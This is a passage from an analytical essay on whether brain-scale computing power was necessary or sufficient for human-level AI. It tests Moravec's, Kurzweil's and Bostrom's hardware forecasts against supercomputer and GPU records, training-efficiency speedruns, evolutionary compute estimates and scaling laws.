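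N is uncertain by several factors of ten, and there is also a problem with what it measures. Moravec counted the instructions that robot-vision programs needed to match a retina, not anything the brain does. If a programmer finds a way to detect an edge with ten instructions instead of 100, Moravec's N falls to a tenth, although no brain has changed. His figure estimates the computing power needed to imitate the brain with the programs of the 1990s, so it can't show that better programs would need as much. Kurzweil did count the brain's own activity, the signals passing through its connections, but he then has to assume that few of those signals are wasted.

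That premise has some support. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so an animal whose brain does useless work wastes a lot of energy. But neurons are unreliable. Connections often fail to pass on a signal, and the brain seems to average over many cells to get a dependable result, which a digital chip doesn't have to do. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children later manage ordinary schooling and work. That suggests a reserve of perhaps a factor of two, which is small compared with the range of estimates for N.

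The brain may lose much more efficiency to slow parts than to unreliable ones. A person recognises a face in less than half a second, and in that time a neuron can fire perhaps a hundred times, so the brain has to finish in about a hundred steps. It can only do that by working on a great many things at once, including possibilities that turn out not to matter. A processor that takes billions of steps a second can try the likeliest possibility first and skip the rest if it fits. McCarthy made the general point in his 1976 notes that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

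The premise that no program could match the brain with far fewer operations is false for some tasks. A person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, it uses 6 × 10^15 operations in that minute, while a processor does the multiplication in one instruction. This fits Moravec's view that evolution organised deliberate reasoning badly and perception well. The premise is most likely to hold for seeing, moving and the unspoken judgement that people bring to everything else.

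ARC-AGI-1 falls between those extremes. It is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best results have mostly come from very large language models. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the company's researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on such puzzles, and that it solved about 76 per cent of the public set. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one NVIDIA H100, a chip that AI laboratories use. The score is the company's own figure, and the same approach solved about 17 per cent of the harder second version of the puzzles.

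Hand-built knowledge has also substituted for compute in text compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, so the size of the compressed file is a measure of the program's knowledge of the language. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* describes a Tufa Labs compressor whose only predictor is a neural network. It took more than seven days on two NVIDIA B200 chips to compress the gigabyte. A rival that combines a neural network with hand-designed models compressed it to 89 megabytes in 49 hours on four ordinary processor cores. The two B200s can do hundreds of times more arithmetic per second than those cores.

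Neither example involves general ability, but Kimi K3 does. It is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes a hobbyist who runs a heavily compressed copy at home at 3.11 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, about the speed of ordinary speech. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, and each of those needs about one multiplication and one addition. So the computer performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token and 6.5 × 10^11 per second, less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure.

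K3 would refute the claim that running a human-level AI requires 10^14 operations per second if it were human-level, but it does not meet Moravec's standard, which includes a body. It also spends many tokens working towards an answer, so a hard question could take the home computer an hour. A defender of the brain estimate can also say that talking uses only a small part of the brain, so we should expect it to need about a hundredth of the estimate. Still, the example rules out the idea that fluent, knowledgeable conversation needs as much computing power as a whole brain.

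The hobbyist's computer had enough arithmetic speed but too little memory. The compressed model takes up 865 gigabytes, and the two graphics cards have 48 gigabytes between them. Moravec wrote in 2004 that, with the machines of the early 1970s, he had needed "enormously more memory" as well as more speed. His forecasts tracked operations per second, so a memory requirement could have made them wrong.

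### Why no theorem sets a minimum

A mathematical lower bound on the computing power required would settle the question without any evidence about brains, but proving it would take an exact description of what a human-level machine must do, which nobody has. McCarthy wrote that people cannot yet say in general which kinds of computation they want to call intelligent.

An exact description would not be enough either. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that nearly all functions of n bits need a number of logic gates that grows exponentially with n, but his argument does not identify any of these functions. For problems whose answers are quick to check, which include most of the ones programmers care about, the best proven lower bound is little more than three gates per bit of input. Moravec estimated that the retina sends the brain about ten million signals a second. If a bound of that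 strength applied to vision, the proven minimum would be about 30 million gate operations a second, less than a millionth of his estimate for the brain.

Mathematicians also have good reasons to believe that some problems take exponentially long in the worst case. McCarthy pointed out that humans often solve particular examples of such problems quickly, though they cannot do so in general. Their success seems to depend on features of the examples that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers have identified. He thought complexity theory had interacted with AI less than people had hoped.

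A lower bound on operations is also meaningless unless it comes with a limit on memory. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length. It would do almost no computing, because it would only look up answers, but its table could not fit into the universe. The closest thing to a real minimum is for memory, since a machine that knows as much as a person has to store that knowledge. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult retains about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which a good computing centre of the 1970s could have kept on disks.

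McCarthy also noted that no general method can prove that a program is the shortest one for its job. This result is about length, not speed, but it is a reason not to expect anyone to prove that a given mind could not be simpler.

### New methods on old budgets

Without a theorem on how much compute is necessary, the best evidence comes from running newer methods with only as much compute as older ones used. If the newer methods perform much better, then compute was not the limit, or not the only one.

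In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recreated one of the first practical uses of a neural network trained by backpropagation. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had taught the original network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes in 1989. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy rebuilt it from their paper, with the same number of training images (7,291, each 16 by 16 pixels) and the same design of about 1,000 neurons. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a workstation.

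He then added newer methods: a better rule for adjusting the weights, copies of the images shifted by a pixel, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one. Mistakes on the 2,007 test images fell from 82 to 32, a drop of about 60 per cent. The network stayed the same size, so the compute needed to run it did not change. Training took three or four times as many passes through the data, which would have meant a week or two on the 1989 workstation, a manageable time for LeCun's team. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks, has students repeat the exercise without enlarging the network.

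So the 1989 reader made more than twice as many mistakes as it had to on that hardware. But Karpathy could try a new idea every few minutes, while each attempt on the old workstation would have taken days. Most of his additions date from the 2010s, when researchers had much faster machines. He also found that the remaining errors were hard to remove without more data and a larger network. Both data and network size have since grown about a hundred-million-fold in the field's largest systems.

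In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that writes software for running AI on ordinary devices, ran recent language models on a Windows 98 machine with a 350 MHz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A network of 260,000 parameters, trained to write children's stories, produced 39 tokens a second. One with 15 million parameters produced about one a second. Meta's Llama 3.2, with just over a billion parameters, took nearly two minutes for each token, so an answer of 100 tokens would have taken three hours. All three speeds correspond to 20 to 30 million arithmetic operations a second.

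Llama 3.2 in that size is far from human-level, but no program of 1998 could converse as well on any hardware. A home computer of the time could have run it, very slowly, but it could not have trained it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and Meta used up to nine trillion tokens, which makes about 7 × 10^22 operations. The Pentium would have needed over 80 million years to do them. Meta also trained the small model partly on the output of larger ones, so the low compute needed to run it depended on those having been built first.

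The cleanest measurements of training compute come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed score in the least time on eight H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Under the rules given in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), it has 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. That loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 27 equally likely ones.

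| Date | Time to reach the target | Speed-up since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026, Brunborg's own figure | 6.7 seconds | 400 |

The hardware stayed the same throughout, so the gains come from methods. The LessWrong post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which covers the contest's earlier years, attributes nearly all of the gains to doing fewer operations and only a factor of about 1.1 to more efficient use of the chips. Because the model's size is limited, the compute needed to run it has barely changed. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, got his time by giving the network hints retrieved from n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens), which left it less to learn.

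In the May before that record, djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen changes to save 0.6 seconds. Most made things worse, and they described the existing recipe as "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed". Five months later the reported time was a twelfth of theirs. They were right about the directions they probed, but anyone who inferred a minimum time from their failures would have been wrong by a factor of at least twelve, on a task far better defined than intelligence.

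These savings may not carry over to larger systems. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warned that some tricks work only at small scale. Others have transferred. Muon, a faster way of adjusting a network's weights that came out of the contest, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. The target is also modest, since a model with a loss of 3.28 can write plausible text but do little else.

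More useful abilities have become cheaper as well. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of what it cost to match the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2026. OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019 to run 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat the model's score on a group of tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. Cheaper hardware explains only part of this 600-fold fall in cost, because the 2026 run also used roughly a fiftieth of the computing capacity, going by the chips' peak speeds. That fraction is approximate because the peak speeds are measured at different levels of precision.

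### A human lifetime as a yardstick

A person also has to learn, so a human life offers an estimate of training compute. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

10^14 operations per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^23 operations

2 × 10^16 operations per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing rate gives the lower total and Kurzweil's the higher. Developers sometimes publish enough information to work out a machine's total, and the research group Epoch AI estimates it for others.

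| System | Training operations | Lifetimes at Moravec's rate | Lifetimes at Kurzweil's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 30 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 200 | 1 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 25 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The largest systems of 2026 probably used more compute than any of these, but their developers have not published totals.

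One rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips could now perform a lifetime of compute at Moravec's rate, 10^23 operations, in about ten days. This assumes the speed NVIDIA reports for training a model of DeepSeek-V3's design, 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^25 operations would take the same rack more than five years, or a cluster of 100,000 such chips about a day and a half if each chip kept that speed.

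The totals in the table record how much compute companies chose to use, so they do not show that human-level AI needs hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of it. A developer with a certain number of chips and a few months trains the best model it can, and has no reason to find out how little would have been enough. OpenAI's 2019 run of 32 chips for a week seemed to be what GPT-2 required until others trained it for a fiftieth of the price.

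The totals also reflect how much text current methods need. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 30,000 times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they start with a brain that evolution has prepared. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that a better learning method could need much less text, and so less compute.

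Total training compute is also a weak indicator of how capable the resulting model is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi looked at figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Such reasoning shifts some of the compute from training to running the model.

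The total compute used to train a system is an upper limit on what human-level AI needs only if the system is human-level, since only then has that amount been shown to work. A system that falls short sets no limit, because better methods might have achieved more with the same number of operations. Whether the systems of 2026 set an upper limit depends on the disputed standard for human-level, but either way their training compute does not establish a minimum.

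The human figure covers one lifetime and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, just as the machine totals leave out failed runs and earlier models. A fair account would include these, and both totals would be far larger.

### Any program, or one that people could find

Brain-scale compute may not have been strictly necessary. Nothing rules out a human-level program that runs on far less than 10^14 operations per second, and the evidence from text and puzzles makes this plausible for at least some abilities. McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were enough is much harder to believe. At K3's 2 × 10^11 operations per token, a machine that executes a million instructions a second would need more than two days for each token, even if it had the memory. McCarthy could reply that K3 is a wasteful program whose designers did not understand what they had built. That can't be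 disproved, but in fifty years no one has produced the program he had in mind.

The claim about programs that people could have found has much better support, at least for training compute. If each of the eight chips in the 6.7-second speedrun performs about 10^15 operations a second, the whole run takes around 5 × 10^16 operations. A PDP-10 at a million instructions a second would need about 1,700 years to do that, and the resulting model could barely stay on topic. That figure is for a recipe that hundreds of people have already made efficient, and it leaves out the computing needed to find the recipe. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents did about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 hours of chip time, to cut a related record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

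There is evidence on the other side. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a neural-network group in Munich, has long argued that others get too much of the credit for deep learning. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) wrote that his team had published many of the field's central ideas within one year, in 1990 and 1991. Other researchers dispute how much of the later work those papers anticipated. But if even part of his account is right, people could invent good methods on machines with a tiny fraction of a brain's power, although those machines could not train a network large enough to show how far the methods would go.

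By METR's classification of the speedrun records, ideas that competitors imported or adapted from existing research account for a factor of about 20 in the 31-fold gain up to March 2026, and ideas invented in the contest account for a factor of 1.6. This suggests that much of what makes a small compute budget go far came from people working with larger ones.

So the amount of compute needed was not constant. Moravec's 1998 figure of 10^14 operations per second was an estimate for running a finished machine, and a useful conversation already takes much less than that. Three months on the factory computer he imagined would have come to about 8 × 10^23 operations, more than GPT-3's training took and less than DeepSeek-V3's. Repeating either training run with later methods will take less compute than the original did.

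## Was brain-scale compute sufficient?

To test whether brain-scale compute was sufficient, we need to know when people first had it. The record for supercomputers is good because TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since 1993, timing them on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations.

TOP500's June 2005 list is the first with a machine above 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran Linpack at 136.8 teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). By November it had doubled in size and reached 280.6 teraflops, and no other system on that month's list exceeded 100. In 1998 Moravec had expected supercomputers to pass the brain within a decade, and by his estimate it took seven years.

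Kurzweil had expected 2 × 10^16 operations per second by 2010. When a machine reached that level depends on whether one uses peak speed, which assumes that every part is always busy, or the lower speed measured on the Linpack benchmark. Sequoia, another IBM machine at Livermore, led the TOP500 list in June 2012. Its peak speed of 20.1 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) was just over Kurzweil's figure, but its measured speed was only 16.3. Titan, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had a measured speed of 17.6 that November. China's Tianhe-2 was the first to pass the level on Linpack, with 33.9 petaflops in June 2013. Kurzweil's date was therefore two or three years too early. In 2001 he had relied partly on IBM's plan for a machine with 10^15 operations per second by 2005, but the first machine that fast arrived in 2008.

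Linpack also suits these machines unusually well. In November 2026 the fastest of them, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2,198 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) on Linpack but only 22 on HPCG, 1 per cent as much, according to TOP500 (2026). HPCG spends most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory. Nobody knows which benchmark is closer to the work of a brain. If HPCG is closer, the best supercomputer of 2026 has only just passed Kurzweil's figure.

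### What $1,000 buys

Both men cared more about the price of a personal machine. In January 2025 NVIDIA released the RTX 5080, a graphics card for games that also runs neural networks, for $999, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* records. Its speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Physicists usually want 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate 16, 8 or even 4, because small errors in individual connections tend not to matter. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* lists these peak speeds:

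| Precision | Trillion operations per second | Moravec's 10^14 = 1 | Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.88 | 0.009 | 0.00004 |
| 32-bit | 56 | 0.56 | 0.003 |
| 16-bit | 225 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 8-bit | 450 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 4-bit | 900 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 1,800 | 18 | 0.09 |

The last row includes multiplications by zero that the card skips. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 for $1,000 at the start of 2025, which is 28 times the highest figure in the table and nearly 900 times the 32-bit figure. The low-precision rows are the fairer comparison, since his curve counts simple neural-connection calculations from 2000 onwards.

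The price has also risen. By August 2026 TechSpot listed the same card at $1,667, so $1,000 bought only 135 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is still above Moravec's level, though it excludes the cost of the rest of the computer.

Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec wrote in 1998 that a brain-scale machine would need 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of the brain's connections. He expected any machine that was fast enough to have enough memory too, because computers had always had about one byte for each instruction per second. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he chose to forecast only speed. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, or one byte for every 3,500 operations per second at 32-bit precision, and holding 100 terabytes would take 6,250 of these cards. Supercomputers have come much closer to the old ratio. Titan had more than 700 terabytes and Sequoia had 1.6 petabytes, so both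 met Moravec's requirement for memory as well as speed.

The forecasts come out as follows.

| Forecast | Hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | $1 million, about 1986 | missed by a factor of about 10,000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 on a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | met |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | met in 2017 at 32-bit precision |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 on a supercomputer by about 2008 | met in 2005 |
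| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | met by 2025 at 16-bit precision, not yet at 32-bit, and far off in memory |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2 × 10^16 on a supercomputer by 2010 | met in 2012 by peak speed, 2013 by measured speed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 on a supercomputer, about 2010 | met in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2005 | the same for $1,000, between 2020 and 2023 | missed; in 2025 still short by a factor of between 6 and 360, depending on the estimate and the precision |

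Moravec's later history of AI's computers shows that his 1976 forecast failed. A mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and was roughly as fast as a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought the power of a hundred PDP-10s, when he had wanted the power of a million. The 1988 forecast for supercomputers was much too cautious. AMD's Radeon HD 5870 graphics card, sold from September 2009 for about $380, had a peak speed of 2.7 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Four of them had a combined peak above 10^13 operations a second and cost about $1,500.

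Kurzweil also estimated the computing power needed to simulate every connection in the brain in detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, puts it at 10^19 calculations per second, 1,000 times his estimate for a program that reproduces only what each brain region does. LineShine would still need to be about 4.5 times faster on Linpack to reach the higher figure.

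### Years of hardware without the AI

If brain-scale compute had been immediately sufficient for human-level AI, it would have arrived in 2005 by Moravec's figure and in 2012 or 2013 by Kurzweil's. Even if the systems of 2026 are human-level, they came at least thirteen years after those dates, so brain-scale compute was not immediately sufficient.

A defender of the hardware thesis can reply that, as Moravec had predicted, nobody used the machines for AI. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sequoia is ranked the world's fastest supercomputer* describes the machine's purpose as extending the life of ageing nuclear weapons such as the B61 and the W78. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers could have done with it.

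The reply gets weaker with each year after that. By late 2009, 37 of AMD's cards had a combined peak of 10^14 operations per second and cost about $14,000, which a university department could have afforded. AI companies have since bought far more computing power, and they use it only for AI. The rack of 72 NVIDIA chips from the last section runs at about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second, six times Kurzweil's figure, and a company with 100,000 such chips has the computing power of 1.6 million brains by Moravec's estimate.

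In late 2012 Theodore Wong, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported something close to this experiment on Sequoia itself. They simulated 530 billion simplified neurons with 137 trillion connections, more connections than Kurzweil gave the human brain, and based the long-distance wiring loosely on a macaque's. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, although Sequoia's peak speed matched Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. The network did not think, and the team never claimed that it would, because nobody knew how to set the connections to make it do so. That knowledge was part of what Kurzweil had called the software of intelligence.

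### Bostrom's lag

Bostrom's 1998 paper was the fullest attempt to show that software would soon follow the hardware. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower limit for human-level AI and about 10^17 as the upper one. He based the upper limit on 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, or 2.5 × 10^17 before rounding. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. BlueGene/L passed the lower limit in 2005 and China's Sunway TaihuLight passed the upper one, by peak speed, in 2016, both within the forecast ranges.

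He thought that people would develop the software by copying the way the brain learns. This requires a learning rule, an initial architecture and rich sensory input, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. The architecture worried him more, because if each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, the work would be enormous.

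His evidence against that was the flexibility of the cortex. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people and no human-like language, but he suggested that a few simple changes might account for the difference. He concluded that engineers needed rather little from neuroscience and might have it in fifteen years, by 2012, an estimate he called "a wild guess".

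Bostrom also answered people who pointed to AI's poor record. He wrote that the hardware available to researchers had been stuck at about a million operations per second for decades, and that this obstacle was now going away. This rebuts the argument that AI must fail because it had failed before. It doesn't show that the remaining obstacles were small, since faster hardware may only reveal other problems.

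In a postscript from October 2005, he noted that BlueGene/L had passed Moravec's estimate and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He pointed to the Blue Brain project, which planned to build an accurate software copy of one column of cortex, about 10,000 neurons, within two or three years. Its researchers published a model of a comparable piece of rat cortex in 2015. In another postscript, from March 2008, he wrote that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he would put the chance of that at less than 50 per cent.

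Bostrom's picture of the software was right in important ways. Today's networks start with a fairly uniform architecture, use one simple learning rule and get nearly all their abilities from data. But in 1998 he thought that backpropagation scaled poorly and worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with trillions of parameters. He expected neuroscience to supply a general learning method, although his paper already discussed the one that mattered. Because an informed forecaster could not tell which software would work, it is hard to trust anyone's estimate of how long software will take.

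When a lag ends also depends on its starting point. A twenty-year lag that starts with the first supercomputer above 10^14 operations per second ended in 2025. One that starts when $1,000 first buys hardware of that speed ends in the 2040s. Moravec chose the second starting point, so his version is still open, as is Kurzweil's software date of 2029. The thesis cannot be tested if its defenders change the starting point each time a date passes.

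### Repeating evolution

The argument that compute could be sufficient through automated search rests on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error without foresight, so some amount of compute, however large, should let a computer do the same with little human insight. Moravec's optimism about trial and error relied on similar reasoning.

In her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated that amount of compute at about 10^41 operations, based on all nervous systems together performing roughly 10^25 operations per second over the billion or so years since the first animals with neurons. She gave this "evolution anchor" a tenth of the weight in her forecast. The total is 200 trillion times the compute that went into Grok 4, and a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips would need about 19 trillion years to perform it.

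By coincidence, Moravec's figures give the same total: 10^18 trials, each a thirty-year lifetime of 10^23 operations, take 10^41 operations. The agreement means little, because nearly all the animals in Cotra's sum were tiny, and the animals in nearly all of Moravec's trials would have had much smaller brains than a human's. Bostrom's assumptions in *Superintelligence* (2014) give a much higher total. He supposed that 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, and at Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years takes 3 × 10^44 operations.

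*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, raises a deeper problem. Evolution might produce intelligent life on only one suitable planet in 10^30. Anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where it happened, so they would see the same history whether evolution was almost certain to produce them or extremely lucky. If it was luck, a computer that repeated the search once would almost certainly fail, and 10^41 operations would be far from sufficient.

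How much this objection weakens the evolutionary argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence. On one view, they should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist, which makes their existence weak evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve on any given planet. On a rival view, they should favour theories on which more observers exist. More observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so this view restores much of the argument's strength. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and both have strange consequences in other cases.

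Shulman and Bostrom also found some evidence that avoids the problem in the separate evolution of clever animals, which Moravec had stressed. People had to find themselves on a planet with intelligent apes, but not necessarily one with clever octopuses or crows, so the evolution of clever animals was probably not a fluke. There is no comparable evidence for the step from clever animals to language and science, because only one lineage has taken it. Some of the luck may also have come early, in the origin of life or of complex cells, which a programmer who starts with artificial neurons can skip.

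The 10^41 estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the creatures' environment, which could far exceed the compute for their brains if the environment has to be detailed. On the other hand, evolution mostly selected for things other than intelligence, while engineers can select for intelligence directly and copy parts of what evolution produced. The estimate could therefore be much too high or much too low.

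Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued for sufficiency without relying on biology in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asked readers to imagine that researchers in 2020 had a trillion times as much compute but no new ideas. A training run could then use about 3 × 10^35 operations, compared with GPT-3's 3 × 10^23. He listed several projects they could try, including a single system that learns to play a huge library of video games while also predicting text, a vastly enlarged GPT-3, a simulated world in which artificial creatures evolve, and detailed models of brains that learn. He thought it very likely that at least one would transform the world. His argument isolates the role of compute because it holds the software fixed.

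But nobody can run the experiment, so readers' answers mostly reflect what they already believe about the methods of 2020. The largest runs of 2025 had covered about three of the twelve factors of ten, and developers changed their methods along the way. If nothing less than 10^35 operations is sufficient, that also doesn't support Moravec or Kurzweil, whose home computers would take more than a million years to perform that many. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in his 2021 dialogue, arguing that biological totals don't indicate how much compute AI will take, because engineers will not use it the way evolution or brains did.

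### What scaling laws promise

Machine-learning researchers have measured a more modest kind of sufficiency. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained many transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. The loss, the error in predicting the next token, fell smoothly as they added compute. It was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent and a million times the compute halved it.

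Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models they fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no model of this kind would get below, however large. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and the best results for a given budget came from about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula then gives:

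| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.96 | 0.27 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 1.83 | 0.14 |
| 3 × 10^27 | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.76 | 0.07 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable part of the error. Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fit, and correcting them changes the numbers but not the pattern.

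This makes compute sufficient to reach a given loss, provided that the developer uses the same method and has enough text of the same kind. Companies can use such a law to plan. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described predicting the final model's loss from test models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Earlier versions of the hardware thesis could not predict any aspect of a machine's performance this precisely.

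The scaling law changes with the training method, though. Hoffmann's team showed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With the same training compute, it beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

A scaling law also predicts loss, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level intelligence, or whether any does. The GPT-4 report said that some abilities were still hard to predict. To conclude from a scaling law that compute is sufficient for human-level AI, one has to assume that a model that predicts text well enough must have acquired the abilities that produced the text. That is plausible for abilities such as grammar and factual knowledge. It is much less clear for skills that people seldom write down, and robots have no collection of recorded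 movements comparable to the text on the web.

### Is scaling enough?

By 2025 the dispute was about whether giving existing methods more compute would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, left the company at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, because he did not expect larger language models to achieve general intelligence.

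Those are opinions, and the same community had been surprised before. Better evidence comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Karpathy, who had early access, said it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and was a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. It scored 37 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, which had learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning (practice on problems with checkable answers), scored 87 per cent. The added training stage improved mathematical performance far more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute did.

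Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He did not think that a hundred times more compute would transform everything, and he pointed out that models still generalise much worse than people. A month earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had argued from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. By his reading, it took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting a model reason for 100 times as long. If he is right, reinforcement learning will become too expensive to scale quite soon.

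The best evidence on the other side is that the new stage kept improving with compute. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that it had used ten times as much compute to train its o3 model for reasoning as it had for the predecessor, o1, with clear gains. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier DeepMind had needed specialised programs, human translation of the problems into formal notation and up to three days to reach a silver-medal score. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was following the same kind of scaling law that pretraining had. He still held the view he had written down in 2017, that compute, data and a scalable objective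 matter much more than clever techniques.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the present method. Amodei treats reinforcement learning and long reasoning as more scaling, because the network and the way it is adjusted are still much the same. Sceptics count them as new ideas, without which compute would have been wasted. The progress since 2024 fits both views. A fair test would keep the whole method fixed and increase only the compute. The closest public examples are GPT-4.5 for pretraining and o3 for reinforcement learning, and their results conflict.

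The sceptics' way of counting seems the right one for the hardware thesis. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast how much compute there would be, but not which training methods would use it, and by 2024 those methods had changed more than once. Scaling laws show that more compute brings predictable gains once someone has found a method that can use it, but they do not show how long it takes to find the next method.

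### Searle's objection

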